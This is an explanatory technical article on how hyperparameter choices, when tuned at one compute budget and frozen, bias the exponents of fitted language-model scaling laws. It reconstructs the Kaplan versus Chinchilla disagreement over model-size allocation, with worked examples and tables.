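# How tuning at a fixed compute budget distorts scaling law extrapolation

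## Scaling laws and the settings that training depends on

A scaling law for language models is a formula that relates how well a model predicts text to the resources used to train it. Researchers fit the formula to small training runs, called pilot runs, and extend it to runs that may be hundreds or thousands of times larger. They use it to choose the size of a large model before training it, to estimate how good it will be, and to compare training methods. Training also depends on settings that the formula leaves out, such as how far each update moves the model's parameters. The best values for these settings change as runs get larger, so a fitted curve partly reflects how well the researchers chose them at each size.

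Researchers extrapolate from small runs because the largest runs are too expensive to repeat. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, observed that such models can typically be trained only once. Epoch AI estimated that the hardware and energy cost of a frontier model's final training run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put OpenAI's 2024 spending on research and development compute at about $5 billion. About $500 million of that paid for the final runs of released models, and the rest went to scaling experiments, synthetic data and other research. When data grows in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of model size. On that basis, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, calculate that one run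 at 1 billion parameters uses as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million, or 65,536 runs at 4 million.

### Loss, parameters, tokens and compute

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A lower loss means better prediction, and a loss of 2 nats means the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct tokens was about 14%. As long as training uses each token only once, the training loss is also a fair estimate of the loss on new text.

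Three quantities describe the scale of a run. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. D is the number of training tokens. C is the compute budget, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that the run may use. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived the usual link between them by counting operations. To process one token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, costs about twice as much again. The total is 6N per token, so

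C = 6ND.

Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their scaling law, had 70 billion parameters (N) and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (D). Its training compute was about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP by the approximation C ≈ 6ND. This approximation leaves out some of the compute used to handle long contexts, and researchers disagree about which parameters N should include, a choice that matters most for very small models.

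### The standard formula and its two exponents

The most widely used scaling law is the one that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by finite training data. Together, these two terms are the reducible loss. Fitting the formula to more than 400 training runs gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

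With those constants, the formula predicts a loss of about 1.94 for Chinchilla and about 1.99 for Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. The two runs used about the same compute. Gopher's size penalty is smaller, but its larger data penalty more than offsets this. In actual tests, Chinchilla did better on nearly every evaluation.

The formula also fixes the best way to spend a given budget. Replacing D with C/(6N) leaves N as the only unknown:

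L − E = A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

The first term falls as N grows and the second rises, so the sum has a minimum. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero, and multiplying through by N, gives the condition

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Solving for N gives the best model size, N*:

N* = [αA/(βB)]^(1/(α+β)) × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

The best model size therefore grows as compute to the power β/(α+β), which is called the allocation exponent. The best number of tokens grows as compute to the power α/(α+β). If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half, so model size and data should grow at the same rate.

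The loss exponent follows from the same condition. At the best allocation the size penalty and the data penalty stand in a constant ratio, so both shrink at the same rate. The size penalty is proportional to N to the power −α, and N* grows as C^(β/(α+β)), which gives

L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

For the constants above, the allocation exponent is about 0.45 (Hoffmann and colleagues report 0.46) and the loss exponent is about 0.15. Increasing compute tenfold therefore removes about 30% of the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes about 90 times as much compute. Even a 0.02 error in the loss exponent changes the predicted reducible loss by about a fifth over a 10,000-fold increase in compute.

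### IsoFLOP curves

Researchers can also measure the allocation exponent without assuming the full formula. They fix a compute budget, train models of several sizes, and give each model as many tokens as the budget allows, so a model half as large gets twice the data. Plotting loss against model size gives a U-shaped IsoFLOP curve. Models on the left are too small to make good use of their data, and models on the right are too large to train on enough tokens within the budget. The minimum of a parabola fitted to these points is an estimate of N* for that budget.

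Hoffmann and colleagues repeated this at nine budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP. On logarithmic axes, the nine estimates of N* lie close to a straight line with a slope of 0.49, which is the allocation exponent. Two other methods in the same paper gave 0.50 and 0.46. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) applied the same procedure to networks whose units exchange discrete pulses and found an exponent of about 0.56 from four budgets. It checked the extrapolated loss with a single run at ten times the largest of those budgets.

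Every point on an IsoFLOP curve is a separate training run with its own model size and training length. If the training settings suit some of those runs better than others, the curve's minimum shifts to a different model size. The estimate of N* will then be wrong, even if the parabola fits as well as before.

### What the settings do, and why their best values move

Hyperparameters are the settings chosen before a training run. Together with the other training choices, they make up the recipe. Most of the hyperparameters that matter here belong to the optimizer, the algorithm that uses gradients to update the parameters. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the parameters would alter the loss fastest. The usual optimizer for language models is AdamW.

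The *learning rate* sets how far each update moves the parameters. If it is too low, the tokens run out before the model has improved as much as it could, and if it is too high, the loss becomes noisy or diverges. Larger models usually need a lower rate, in part because each internal value depends on more parameters, so changing them all by the same amount has a larger effect. Gopher's peak rate was 4 × 10^-5, while Chinchilla, a quarter of its size, used 1 × 10^-4.

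Longer runs also favour a lower learning rate. Gradients are noisy because each is computed from a sample of the data. Smaller steps average out more of this noise but make slower progress, so they suit longer runs better. *Theory of Optimal Learning Rate Schedules and Scaling Laws for a Random Feature Model* (2026) shows in a simplified setting that this noise can shift the best rate as training gets longer, by an amount that depends on the task and the model. Empirical rules differ on how much to lower the rate. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) adopts a fit by Bjorck and colleagues in which, at fixed model size, the best peak rate is proportional to the number of tokens to the power −0.32, which roughly halves the rate for a run ten times longer. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) found that dividing the rate by the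 square root of the length ratio worked almost perfectly, which cuts it to about a third for the same increase in length.

*Warmup* is the start of a run, when the learning rate climbs from near zero to its peak. It prevents large updates while the optimizer's running averages are based on only a few gradients. A warmup length that works for a long run can ruin a short one. Kaplan and colleagues used a warmup of 3,000 updates of about half a million tokens each, or 1.57 billion tokens, which was about 1% of the full run they planned for. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 10 million parameters would train on only 200 million tokens, so its run would end before the warmup did.

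*Decay* lowers the learning rate after its peak, often along a cosine curve, which reduces the noise in the final parameters. Its best length depends directly on the length of the run. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the loss became clearly worse when the cosine schedule was more than 25% longer than the training run.

The *batch size* is the number of tokens whose gradients the optimizer averages before each update. A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient but leaves fewer updates in a run of the same length. At half a million tokens per batch, the 10-million-parameter model above would get fewer than 400 updates. Halving the batch can help small models a good deal. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that it lowered the final training loss by 2.7% to 5.1% in its experiments. Large runs can use larger batches. Kaplan and colleagues estimated a critical batch size, beyond which adding tokens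 to each update saves little time, and found that it rises as the loss falls.

AdamW's *β2* (unrelated to the β in the loss formula) sets the length of a running average of squared gradients. The optimizer divides each parameter's update by the square root of that average, so that parameters with large gradients do not move too far. A β2 of 0.95 averages over roughly the last 20 updates, and 0.999 over roughly the last 1,000. Gradients from smaller batches are noisier, so they need a longer average. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, got poor results at small batch sizes until they raised β2 above 0.95. Small models tend to do best with small batches, so the best β2 also depends on model size.

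*Weight decay* shrinks every parameter slightly at each update, which gradually erases the effect of earlier updates. If η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay, an update fades over about 1/(ηλ) further updates. With b tokens per batch the run has D/b updates, so the fading time as a fraction of the run is

τ = b/(ηλD).

In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) confirmed that the best weight decay rises in proportion to batch size when N and D are fixed, and found that the best τ follows a power law in tokens per parameter. Making a run ten times longer without changing the batch size, learning rate or weight decay makes τ ten times shorter, which may not suit the new run.

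These dependencies interact, because a new batch size changes the best learning rate, and both change the best weight decay. Some developers therefore predict these settings. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for instance, expresses peak learning rate and weight decay as power laws in model size, tokens and batch size, and uses these laws to set both values for each pilot run.

### The tuned frontier and the curve of a fixed recipe

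The standard formula predicts loss from parameter count N and training tokens D, but loss also depends on the training recipe, which includes the learning rate, batch size and warmup. There are two ways to remove the recipe as a variable. One is to search for the best recipe at every compute budget and record the lowest loss, which gives the tuned frontier. The other is to choose a recipe at one budget and use it at all the others, which gives a fixed-recipe curve. This curve can touch the tuned frontier at budgets where its recipe is the best one, and it lies above the frontier everywhere else.

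A scaling law normally refers to the tuned frontier, meaning the best attainable loss for a given number of parameters and tokens. Lourie and colleagues give this as the reason the formula omits the hyperparameters. Porian and colleagues say that L(N, D) is in principle the loss under the best possible architecture and training method. In practice they, like most researchers, run a single configuration for each pair of N and D and rely on earlier tuning to make it a good one.

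In their early work, Kaplan and colleagues used a nearly fixed recipe. Unless they noted otherwise, they trained every model for 250,000 steps with the same batch size, the same 3,000-step warmup and the same cosine decay to zero. They had reason to think this was harmless, since they had tried various learning rates and schedules and found that the schedule made little difference to models trained to convergence, and they later adjusted their compute figures for batch size. But the best way to use a small compute budget is to stop training well before convergence, where the schedule can matter much more. Hoffmann and colleagues, who arrived at a different allocation exponent, varied some settings with scale. They matched the decay to the length of each run and gave larger models a lower learning rate, but took most other settings from earlier work and rules of thumb.

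Nobody reaches the tuned frontier exactly, since any finite search can miss the best recipe. This shortfall distorts the fitted exponents if it changes with scale. If imperfect tuning raised the reducible loss by the same 5% at every budget, the fitted curve would be too high but both exponents would be right. If it raised the loss by 20% at the smallest budget and not at all at the largest, the curve would be too steep. A recipe that suits only the small runs would make the curve too shallow.

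## Why a recipe tuned at one budget changes the measured slope

The further a run's compute budget is from the one where its recipe was tuned, the worse the run performs compared with one tuned at its own budget. The size and direction of the resulting error in the fitted exponent depend on how fast this gap grows and where the pilot runs fall relative to the tuning budget.

### The penalty for a setting left in place

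Take one setting, such as the learning rate, and let h be its logarithm. At budget C its best value is h*(C), and the loss there is L*(C), the tuned frontier. The loss is flat at its minimum, so a small error in h costs nothing to first order, and the leading term is the square of the error:

L(C, h) = L*(C) + ½κ(h − h*(C))²

The curvature κ measures how sharply the loss rises away from the best value. Lourie, He and Cho (2025) tested the quadratic shape in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* by training 1,024 random configurations on each of three tasks: language-model pretraining, fine-tuning and image classification. The loss fitted a quadratic plus normally distributed noise near the best settings, in a region covering a third to a half of the space they searched.

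The best values of many settings follow rough power laws in scale, so h* moves along a straight line in log C. Suppose it moves by s for each decade, meaning each tenfold increase in compute. A recipe tuned at budget C₀ keeps h at h*(C₀). At a distance of x decades the error in h is sx, and the penalty is

½κs²x² = px², with p = ½κs².

The penalty is p one decade away from the tuning budget, 4p two decades away, and 16p four decades away. Because s is squared, the penalty is the same whether the best value rises or falls with scale. If several settings are frozen at once, the penalty still grows with the square of the distance in decades, with a single combined p.

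The slope of px² is 2px, which is zero at C₀, so the fixed-recipe curve has the same height and slope as the tuned frontier at the tuning budget. This is an example of what economists call the envelope theorem. But the curve's second derivative exceeds the frontier's by 2p everywhere, so it bends upward more than the frontier does. Measuring the slope at exactly C₀ would give the right exponent, but fitting a scaling law requires a range of budgets, and over a range the extra curvature changes the fitted slope.

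### Which way the slope moves

Tuning the recipe at the largest pilot budget makes the measured slope too steep, because part of the improvement from one pilot to the next comes from getting closer to the budget the recipe was tuned for. Tuning at the smallest budget makes the slope too flat, and tuning in the middle of the range makes the two errors nearly cancel.

A least-squares line fitted to evenly spaced points on a parabola has the parabola's slope at the midpoint of the range. If the tuning budget is d decades from that midpoint, and the reducible loss at the midpoint is R, the exponent is wrong by about 2pd/(R ln 10).

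An invented example shows how this affects a forecast. The reducible loss on the tuned frontier is 1.0 at 10^19 FLOP, and the loss exponent is 0.100. The pilots are at 10^17, 10^18 and 10^19 FLOP, and the penalty p is 0.02. The floor is known, so the fit is a straight line through the logarithms of the reducible loss. The last column gives the unchanged recipe's score at 10^23 FLOP.

| Recipe | 10^17 | 10^18 | 10^19 | Fitted exponent | Forecast at 10^23 | Actual loss at 10^23 |
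|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retuned at every budget | 1.585 | 1.259 | 1.000 | 0.100 | 0.398 | 0.398 |
| Tuned at 10^19 | 1.665 | 1.279 | 1.000 | 0.111 | 0.360 | 0.718 |
| Tuned at 10^18 | 1.605 | 1.259 | 1.020 | 0.098 | 0.410 | 0.898 |
| Tuned at 10^17 | 1.585 | 1.279 | 1.080 | 0.083 | 0.498 | 1.118 |

The rule of thumb gives an exponent error of 0.014 for tuning at either end of the budget range. The actual error is 0.011 for tuning at the top and 0.017 for tuning at the bottom. The errors differ because a penalty of 0.08 is 8% of the reducible loss at 10^19 but only 5% at 10^17. The pilot runs don't reveal the problem, since even in the worst case the fitted line passes within about 1.5% of every point.

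The forecast is also wrong for the recipe that produced it. At 10^23 FLOP, the recipe tuned at 10^19 would have a loss of about 0.72, twice the forecast of 0.360. The frontier's loss there is 0.398, and the recipe's penalty adds 0.02 × 4² = 0.32. The recipe's loss would stop improving near 10^22 FLOP, at about 0.68, and then get worse. Because its loss is a power law plus a parabola, a straight line through three of its points describes neither the frozen recipe nor the frontier.

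The direction rule depends on knowing the floor. If the floor must be fitted too, the extra upward bend can make the fitted floor too high. For the pilots tuned at 10^19, the fit then gives an exponent of 0.141, a floor 0.27 too high and a forecast of 0.471, which is too pessimistic instead of too optimistic. For the pilots tuned at 10^17, it gives an exponent of 0.187, which is too steep instead of too flat, and a forecast of 0.78.

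In the blog post *On the Difficulty of Extrapolation with NN Scaling*, Luke Metz describes choosing a learning rate for small image classifiers, with hidden layers 64 to 256 units wide, and keeping it for wider ones. The losses of eight models fell on a straight line across more than two orders of magnitude in width. When extended by a little over one more order of magnitude, the line predicted a far lower loss than the larger model reached. A sweep of 432 runs, covering 12 widths and 12 learning rates, then showed that the best learning rate shrinks as width grows. With a smaller rate, the large model came close to the original forecast. In this case, the line predicted the loss of a tuned model fairly well, but not the loss with the original learning rate. Porian and colleagues found a related pattern in language models, where a power law with a floor extrapolated well for runs with tuned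 optimizer settings but poorly for their other experiments.

A frozen setting can also flatten the slope within the pilot range. *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* (2026) measured this in a small classifier that learns to copy the labels of a fixed "teacher", with loss plotted against data instead of compute. SignGD, one of the optimizers it tested, uses only the sign of each gradient component and needs larger batches as the data grows. With learning rate and batch size both tuned, the exponent was 0.315. With the batch size frozen at 64 and only the learning rate retuned, it fell to 0.188 over all budgets and to 0.080 over the last tenfold increase in data. Freezing the batch size at 256 lowered the exponent less, to 0.280 over all budgets and 0.240 over the last tenfold increase. A small batch suits small budgets, so freezing it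 should flatten the slope.

By contrast, the exponent for Adam, the optimizer from which AdamW derives, changed little. It was 0.341 when both batch size and learning rate were tuned, and 0.332 when the batch size was frozen at 64 and only the learning rate was retuned, because the new learning rate made up for the wrong batch size. A frozen setting affects the slope only through the penalty that remains after the other settings are retuned.

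### How large the penalty is, and what happens if it fades

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ArchSpace*, measured every part of the penalty. They trained two families of language models at five budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP, with a grid of learning rates and batch sizes for each model size. They fitted these runs with a tuned loss surface plus a penalty that, near the optimum, is quadratic in the logarithms of both settings. In the family based on the Qwen3.5 architecture, the best learning rate falls as C^−0.27 along the best allocation, and the best batch size rises as C^0.24. With their coefficients, freezing both settings adds about 0.02 to the loss per squared decade of compute near 10^19 FLOP, the same as in the invented example. Freezing the learning rate alone would add about a third as much.

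Their fit also shows that the loss is much easier to predict than the best settings. It matched the losses of all the swept runs to within 0.25% on average, while its predicted best learning rate was off by an average of 35%. Near a flat minimum, a sizeable error in a setting barely changes the loss.

The penalty can be far smaller than 0.02. In *Dobb*, Fong, Yu and Zhang (2026) swept AdamW's learning rate at four model sizes from 62 million to 354 million parameters and fitted a parabola with the same curvature at every size. The best rate fell only as model size to the power −0.14, and a rate wrong by a factor of two raised the loss by about 0.009. These results imply a penalty of less than 0.001 per squared decade of compute, which would change the example's exponent by less than 0.001. But the sweeps held batch size fixed, so this estimate excludes any penalty from batch size.

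The parabola's shape and the steady drift of the best setting are both assumptions, and both can fail far from the tuning budget. Fong and colleagues found that the loss departed from their parabola when the learning rate was off by more than a factor of two. The full penalty term in *ArchSpace* rises faster than a parabola. With the curvature held constant, it would be more than twice as large as the quadratic version four orders of magnitude from the tuning budget, which would make the frozen recipe in the example even worse.

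The best setting may also change abruptly as the network grows. In *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025) give a synthetic example in which the best learning rate jumps at a width of 8,192, which tuning on narrower networks would not have revealed. They mainly study the case where the best settings converge as the network widens. Using a small network's settings on a very large one then raises the large network's loss by an amount proportional to the square of the distance between their optima. They call transfer "fast" if this increase shrinks faster than the gap in loss between the two networks, which requires the distance between the optima to shrink faster than the square root of that gap.

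The curvature κ may also change with scale. Lourie and colleagues found that sensitivity to settings fades as models grow, and in the *ArchSpace* fit the curvature falls roughly as C^−0.16, or about 30% per decade. The slope at the tuning budget is still right, because the penalty and its first derivative are still zero there. Elsewhere the errors change. Suppose p in the invented example is 0.02 for runs at 10^19 FLOP and falls by 30% per decade, so that it is about 0.042 at 10^17 and 0.005 at 10^23:

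- Pilots tuned at 10^19 now give an exponent of 0.122 and a forecast of 0.323, a larger error than before, because the mistuned runs are the small, sensitive ones.
- Pilots tuned at 10^17 still give 0.083, with a forecast of 0.499. The run that pulls their slope down is the one at 10^19, where p has not changed.
- Pilots tuned at 10^18 give 0.101 and 0.398, almost exactly right.

The recipe tuned at 10^19 would score about 0.47 if run at 10^23, instead of 0.72. Fading sensitivity makes an old recipe less harmful on a large run, but it makes a forecast from small pilots worse if the recipe was tuned at the top of their range. The near-perfect result for the middle budget is partly luck. If the penalty shrank exactly as fast as the reducible loss, tuning at the midpoint would give exactly the right exponent.

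### What a small error in loss means in compute

Errors of a few percent in loss matter because loss falls so slowly with compute. If loss is proportional to C^−α, taking logarithms and differentiating gives

dC/C = −(1/α) dL/L.

Here α is the exponent of the total loss, not of the model-size term in the standard formula. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, note that estimates of α go as low as 0.05. At that value, a 2% error in loss becomes a 40% error in compute. This conversion is exact only for very small changes, and lowering the loss by 2% would actually take about 50% more compute.

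Close to the loss floor, the same percentage reduction in loss takes much more compute. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, cutting Chinchilla's predicted loss by 2% would take about three times the compute, because 2% of the total is about a sixth of the reducible loss. In the invented example, the tuned frontier reaches 0.360, the loss forecast from pilots tuned at 10^19, only at 2.8 times the target compute. It reaches 0.498, the forecast from pilots tuned at 10^17, at about a ninth of the target compute.

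The error also distorts comparisons between two methods unless it affects both equally. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) compared a standard architecture with "looped" models, which reuse layers, and with models that grow during training. When the recipes stayed constant across scales, the advantage of the looped and grown models seemed to increase with scale. Adjusting the standard model's learning rate with scale improved its results substantially and reduced that advantage. The error can also hide a real improvement in the exponent. When another modified architecture used settings tuned for the standard model, its gain appeared constant across scales.

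### The allocation exponent is wrong even at the tuning budget

With a recipe tuned at one budget, the loss exponent is right at least at that budget. Zhao and Ren (2026) prove in *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* that the allocation exponent is generally wrong even there. It depends on the curvature of the loss, and freezing the recipe makes that curvature wrong at every budget.

The condition for the best model size, that equal percentage increases in parameters and in tokens lower the loss equally, involves only slopes. A recipe tuned for the best run at that budget gets those slopes right, so the minimum of the IsoFLOP curve stays in the correct place. The allocation exponent describes how the minimum moves as the budget changes, and for that the rate at which the slopes themselves change matters too. For the standard formula,

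a = L_DD/(L_NN + L_DD),

where L_NN and L_DD are the second derivatives of the loss in log N and log D at the best allocation.

Suppose the best batch size depends mainly on the number of training tokens. At a slightly larger budget, a batch size tuned at the original budget hurts a small model trained on many tokens more than a large model trained on few. The lowest measured loss therefore shifts toward larger models, and the fitted exponent for optimal model size against compute is too high.

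Zhao and Ren express the excess curvature as a Schur complement, a standard matrix operation that removes some variables from a quadratic function by setting them to their best values. Here the variables are the training settings, and the Schur complement is the curvature that retuning would eliminate. Calculating it requires measuring how far the best settings move as N and D change, and how sharply the loss rises when the settings are wrong.

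For a single setting the result is fairly simple. Let the logarithm of its best value move by s_N for each unit of log N and by s_D for each unit of log D, using natural logarithms throughout. Along the best allocation it then moves by s_C = a·s_N + (1 − a)·s_D for each unit of log C. Zhao and Ren's expression for the error in the allocation exponent reduces to

κ(s_D − s_N)s_C / [K + κ(s_D − s_N)²],

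where K is the curvature of the tuned IsoFLOP curve at its minimum. The error is zero if the best setting depends only on total compute, because then s_D equals s_N. Otherwise it can go either way. In the *ArchSpace* fit, the best batch size rises with tokens and hardly changes with model size, so freezing it pushes the exponent up. The best learning rate falls faster with model size than with tokens, so freezing it alone pushes the exponent down. With both frozen, the effect of batch size wins. A rough calculation that combines those curvatures with the loss surface of Hoffmann and colleagues gives an upward error of about 0.04 at 10^19 FLOP.

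The separation matters because the true exponent may also change with scale. Zhao and Ren show that if the training data mixes domains that saturate at different speeds, the exponent of the tuned frontier falls as budgets grow. A model-size penalty made up of several power laws can make the exponent rise. Subtracting the Schur complement from the measured curvature leaves this real drift.

Zhao and Ren ran a more limited test on real language models, using 245 of the Chinchilla training runs, which Besiroglu and colleagues had digitized. They fitted the 221 runs with at most 4 billion parameters and held out the 24 larger ones. The power-law fit to all 221 gave an allocation exponent of 0.671. Dropping the 16 runs with a loss above 3.15 lowered it to 0.557, and fitting a quadratic surface to the remaining runs instead lowered it further to 0.529. A reference fit that included the large models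 and used the same loss cutoff gave 0.484.

The first drop would be expected if the high-loss runs were short and badly tuned. But the digitized data include only model size, tokens and loss, not learning-rate schedules, so the cutoff is a proxy for poor tuning. It would also remove a well-tuned run that was small or short enough to have a high loss. Hoffmann and colleagues had also matched the learning-rate decay to the length of each run, which makes a frozen schedule a less obvious explanation. The second drop, from 0.557 to 0.529, came from changing the formula while keeping the same runs. Trimming also had mixed effects on prediction. It reduced the average error from 1.92% to 1.34% on the 23 held-out runs below the cutoff, but raised it from 1.96% to 2.34% on all 24.

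Zhao and Ren did not estimate the Schur complement from these runs, and their frozen-recipe curve comes from a simulation. The fall from 0.671 to 0.557 could therefore come from bias due to frozen settings, errors in the curve fitting, or real curvature at small scale. Telling these apart would require training the same grid of model sizes and token counts twice, once with a frozen recipe and once with retuned settings.

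## The Kaplan and Chinchilla disagreement, reproduced step by step

The best documented case of tuning distorting a scaling law is a disagreement about how quickly model size should grow with compute. Kaplan and colleagues first fitted an allocation exponent of 0.88, then adjusted it for batch size and recommended 0.73. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found about 0.5. In 2024, Porian and colleagues reproduced the Kaplan result and removed the causes of the discrepancy one at a time until they reached the Hoffmann result.

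### What the exponents meant for the models people built

With an exponent of 0.73, the optimal model for ten times the compute is 5.4 times as large and is trained on 1.9 times as many tokens. With an exponent of 0.5, model size and tokens each grow by a factor of 3.2. These differences compound over several orders of magnitude. For Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, Kaplan and colleagues' adjusted law, applied at their critical batch size, gives about 490 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens. Their unadjusted law gives 3.7 trillion parameters and 26 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues' first method gives 67 billion parameters and 1.5 trillion tokens.

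Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "big models may be more important than big data", and Porian and colleagues credit their scaling law with influencing the size of OpenAI's GPT-3 and several later models. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 tokens per parameter. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and about half a token per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that a model of GPT-3's size would be compute-optimal only if trained on 3.7 trillion tokens, which takes about 12 times GPT-3's compute.

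Hoffmann and colleagues tested the two laws at 10^21 FLOP by training one model of 4.74 billion parameters, close to Kaplan and colleagues' recommendation, and one of 2.80 billion, close to their own. Both models had the same batch size, peak learning rate and depth-to-width ratio, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss. The result also held at Gopher's compute budget, where Chinchilla, with a quarter of Gopher's parameters, scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. Developers moved to smaller models and more data, and many now train past the compute-optimal point because a small model is cheaper to use. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that switching from Kaplan's allocation to Chinchilla's improves efficiency less than tenfold across much of the range of budgets in use.

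### The schedule as a suspect

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement partly to the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every model and read off the loss at intermediate points. Partway through a cosine decay planned for 130 billion tokens, the learning rate is still high, so the loss is higher than it would be in a run designed to stop there. This makes training on less data look less effective than it is. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that this contributed to Kaplan and colleagues' conclusion that model size should grow faster than data. They also cited differences in scale. Most of their own models had more than 500 million parameters, while many of the models in the earlier study had fewer than 100 million, and Hoffmann and colleagues saw slight curvature in the relation between compute and the best model size.

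Their experiments showed that a mismatched decay raises the loss, but not that it changes the allocation exponent, which depends on where the minimum of each IsoFLOP curve lies. If the missing decay raises the loss of every model on a curve by a similar amount, the minimum stays where it was.

A schedule also includes warmup, so the hypothesis could cover both warmup and decay. Porian and colleagues read it as a claim about decay, because Hoffmann and colleagues varied only the decay in their supporting experiment and later researchers had understood it that way.

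### Rebuilding the law

Porian and colleagues trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, in more than 900 runs. They trained on RefinedWeb, which has about 600 billion tokens of web text, and OpenWebText2, which has about 30 billion tokens and resembles the data Kaplan and colleagues used. They located the best model size on an IsoFLOP curve for each of 12 compute budgets, from 1.25 × 10^16 to 2.56 × 10^19 FLOP, then fitted a power law to the 12 estimates.

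The reproduction began with Kaplan and colleagues' batch size, warmup, decay and method of counting parameters. It used a newer architecture, modelled on Meta's Llama, and the same learning rate for every model size. Each row below adds a correction to the setup in the row above, except the last, which goes back to a constant learning rate after warmup.

| Experiment | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Best tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
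|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan-style reproduction | 0.835 | 0.864 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Last layer's compute counted | 0.706 | 0.699 | 9 to 232 |
| Warmup shortened | 0.602 | 0.603 | 7 to 50 |
| Decay matched to each run | 0.571 | 0.574 | 10 to 39 |
| Learning rate, batch size and β2 set by model size | 0.497 | 0.518 | 14 to 16 |

The last column shows the same change through the best ratio of tokens to parameters. In the reproduction, this ratio falls steeply as budgets grow, but after all the corrections it is nearly constant.

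### The last layer: an error of accounting

A language model has a large embedding table at its input and a large output layer, called the head. The embedding table turns each token into a vector by lookup, which takes almost no compute. The head turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, which takes a full matrix multiplication. The head has as many parameters as the model's width times the vocabulary size.

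Kaplan and colleagues left the embeddings out of N because models of different depths then fell on a single trend. They also left the head out of their compute total. Porian and colleagues suggest this may be because the head shared its parameters with the embedding table. The omission is minor for a large model, since the head accounts for 8% of the parameters in the 901-million-parameter model. In the smallest model it accounts for 94%, and leaving it out reduces the count from 5.2 million to 0.33 million.

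At the same nominal budget, the smallest model uses about 16 times as much compute as the formula counts, while the largest uses only 9% more. This makes small models look more efficient than they are, so the estimated best size is too low at small budgets and nearly right at large ones, which makes the fitted line too steep. Counting the head's compute lowers the exponent by 0.13 on RefinedWeb and 0.17 on OpenWebText2.

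This correction changes only the numbers for model size and compute, not the models or their losses. A researcher could make this mistake even with perfectly tuned runs, and could correct it without retraining. The remaining corrections all need new runs.

### A warmup longer than the run

Kaplan and colleagues' fixed warmup of 1.57 billion tokens can be longer than a small training run. At Porian and colleagues' final ratio of about 15 tokens per parameter, their smallest compute budget is enough to train a 12-million-parameter model on about 180 million tokens. That run would end a ninth of the way through the warmup, with the learning rate at a ninth of its peak. Their largest budget is enough to train a model with about 530 million parameters on 8 billion tokens, and the warmup would take up a fifth of that run.

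Even within one small budget, the warmup hurts larger models more. A smaller model trains on more tokens for the same compute, so it gets further through the warmup and reaches a higher learning rate. The model with the lowest loss is therefore too small and trained on too many tokens. Once budgets are large enough to complete the warmup, the best number of tokens hardly rises, so most of the extra compute goes into model size. As a result, the fitted line for the best model size against compute starts too low and rises too steeply.

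Porian and colleagues replaced the fixed warmup with one whose length in tokens equals the model's parameter count. The best run at each budget then lasted at least five times as long as its warmup, and the exponent fell by about 0.10 on both datasets. The warmup doesn't have to match the model size exactly. In a test with 108 million parameters and 2.1 billion tokens, warmups from a quarter to four times the model size gave losses within 0.02 of one another. A warmup of 16 times the model size, slightly longer than Kaplan and colleagues', raised the loss by about 0.05.

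### Decay, which hardly mattered

None of the compute-optimal runs needed more than 10 billion tokens. With a cosine schedule planned for 131 billion tokens, the learning rate falls by less than 1.5% in such a run, so the reproduction had effectively used a constant rate. To test Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation, Porian and colleagues trained a separate model for every combination of model size and budget, with a cosine schedule that decayed to 1% of the peak rate by the end of each run.

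The exponent moved from 0.602 to 0.571, much less than the remaining gap. The last experiment in the table is stronger evidence, because it reaches 0.497 with no decay. Matched decay is therefore not needed to recover the allocation exponent, although it clearly lowers the loss. It also takes more compute, 2.99 × 10^20 FLOP against 1.54 × 10^20 for a fixed schedule. A cosine run gives a usable loss only at its end, while a run at a constant rate gives one at every budget it passes through.

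### Batch size, learning rate and β2

With the batch fixed at half a million tokens, the 180-million-token run above gets only about 340 updates, while the run at the largest budget gets about 15,000. As with warmup, the effect is worst for the runs with the fewest tokens. At a given compute budget those runs have the largest models, so at a small budget the fixed batch favours models that are too small.

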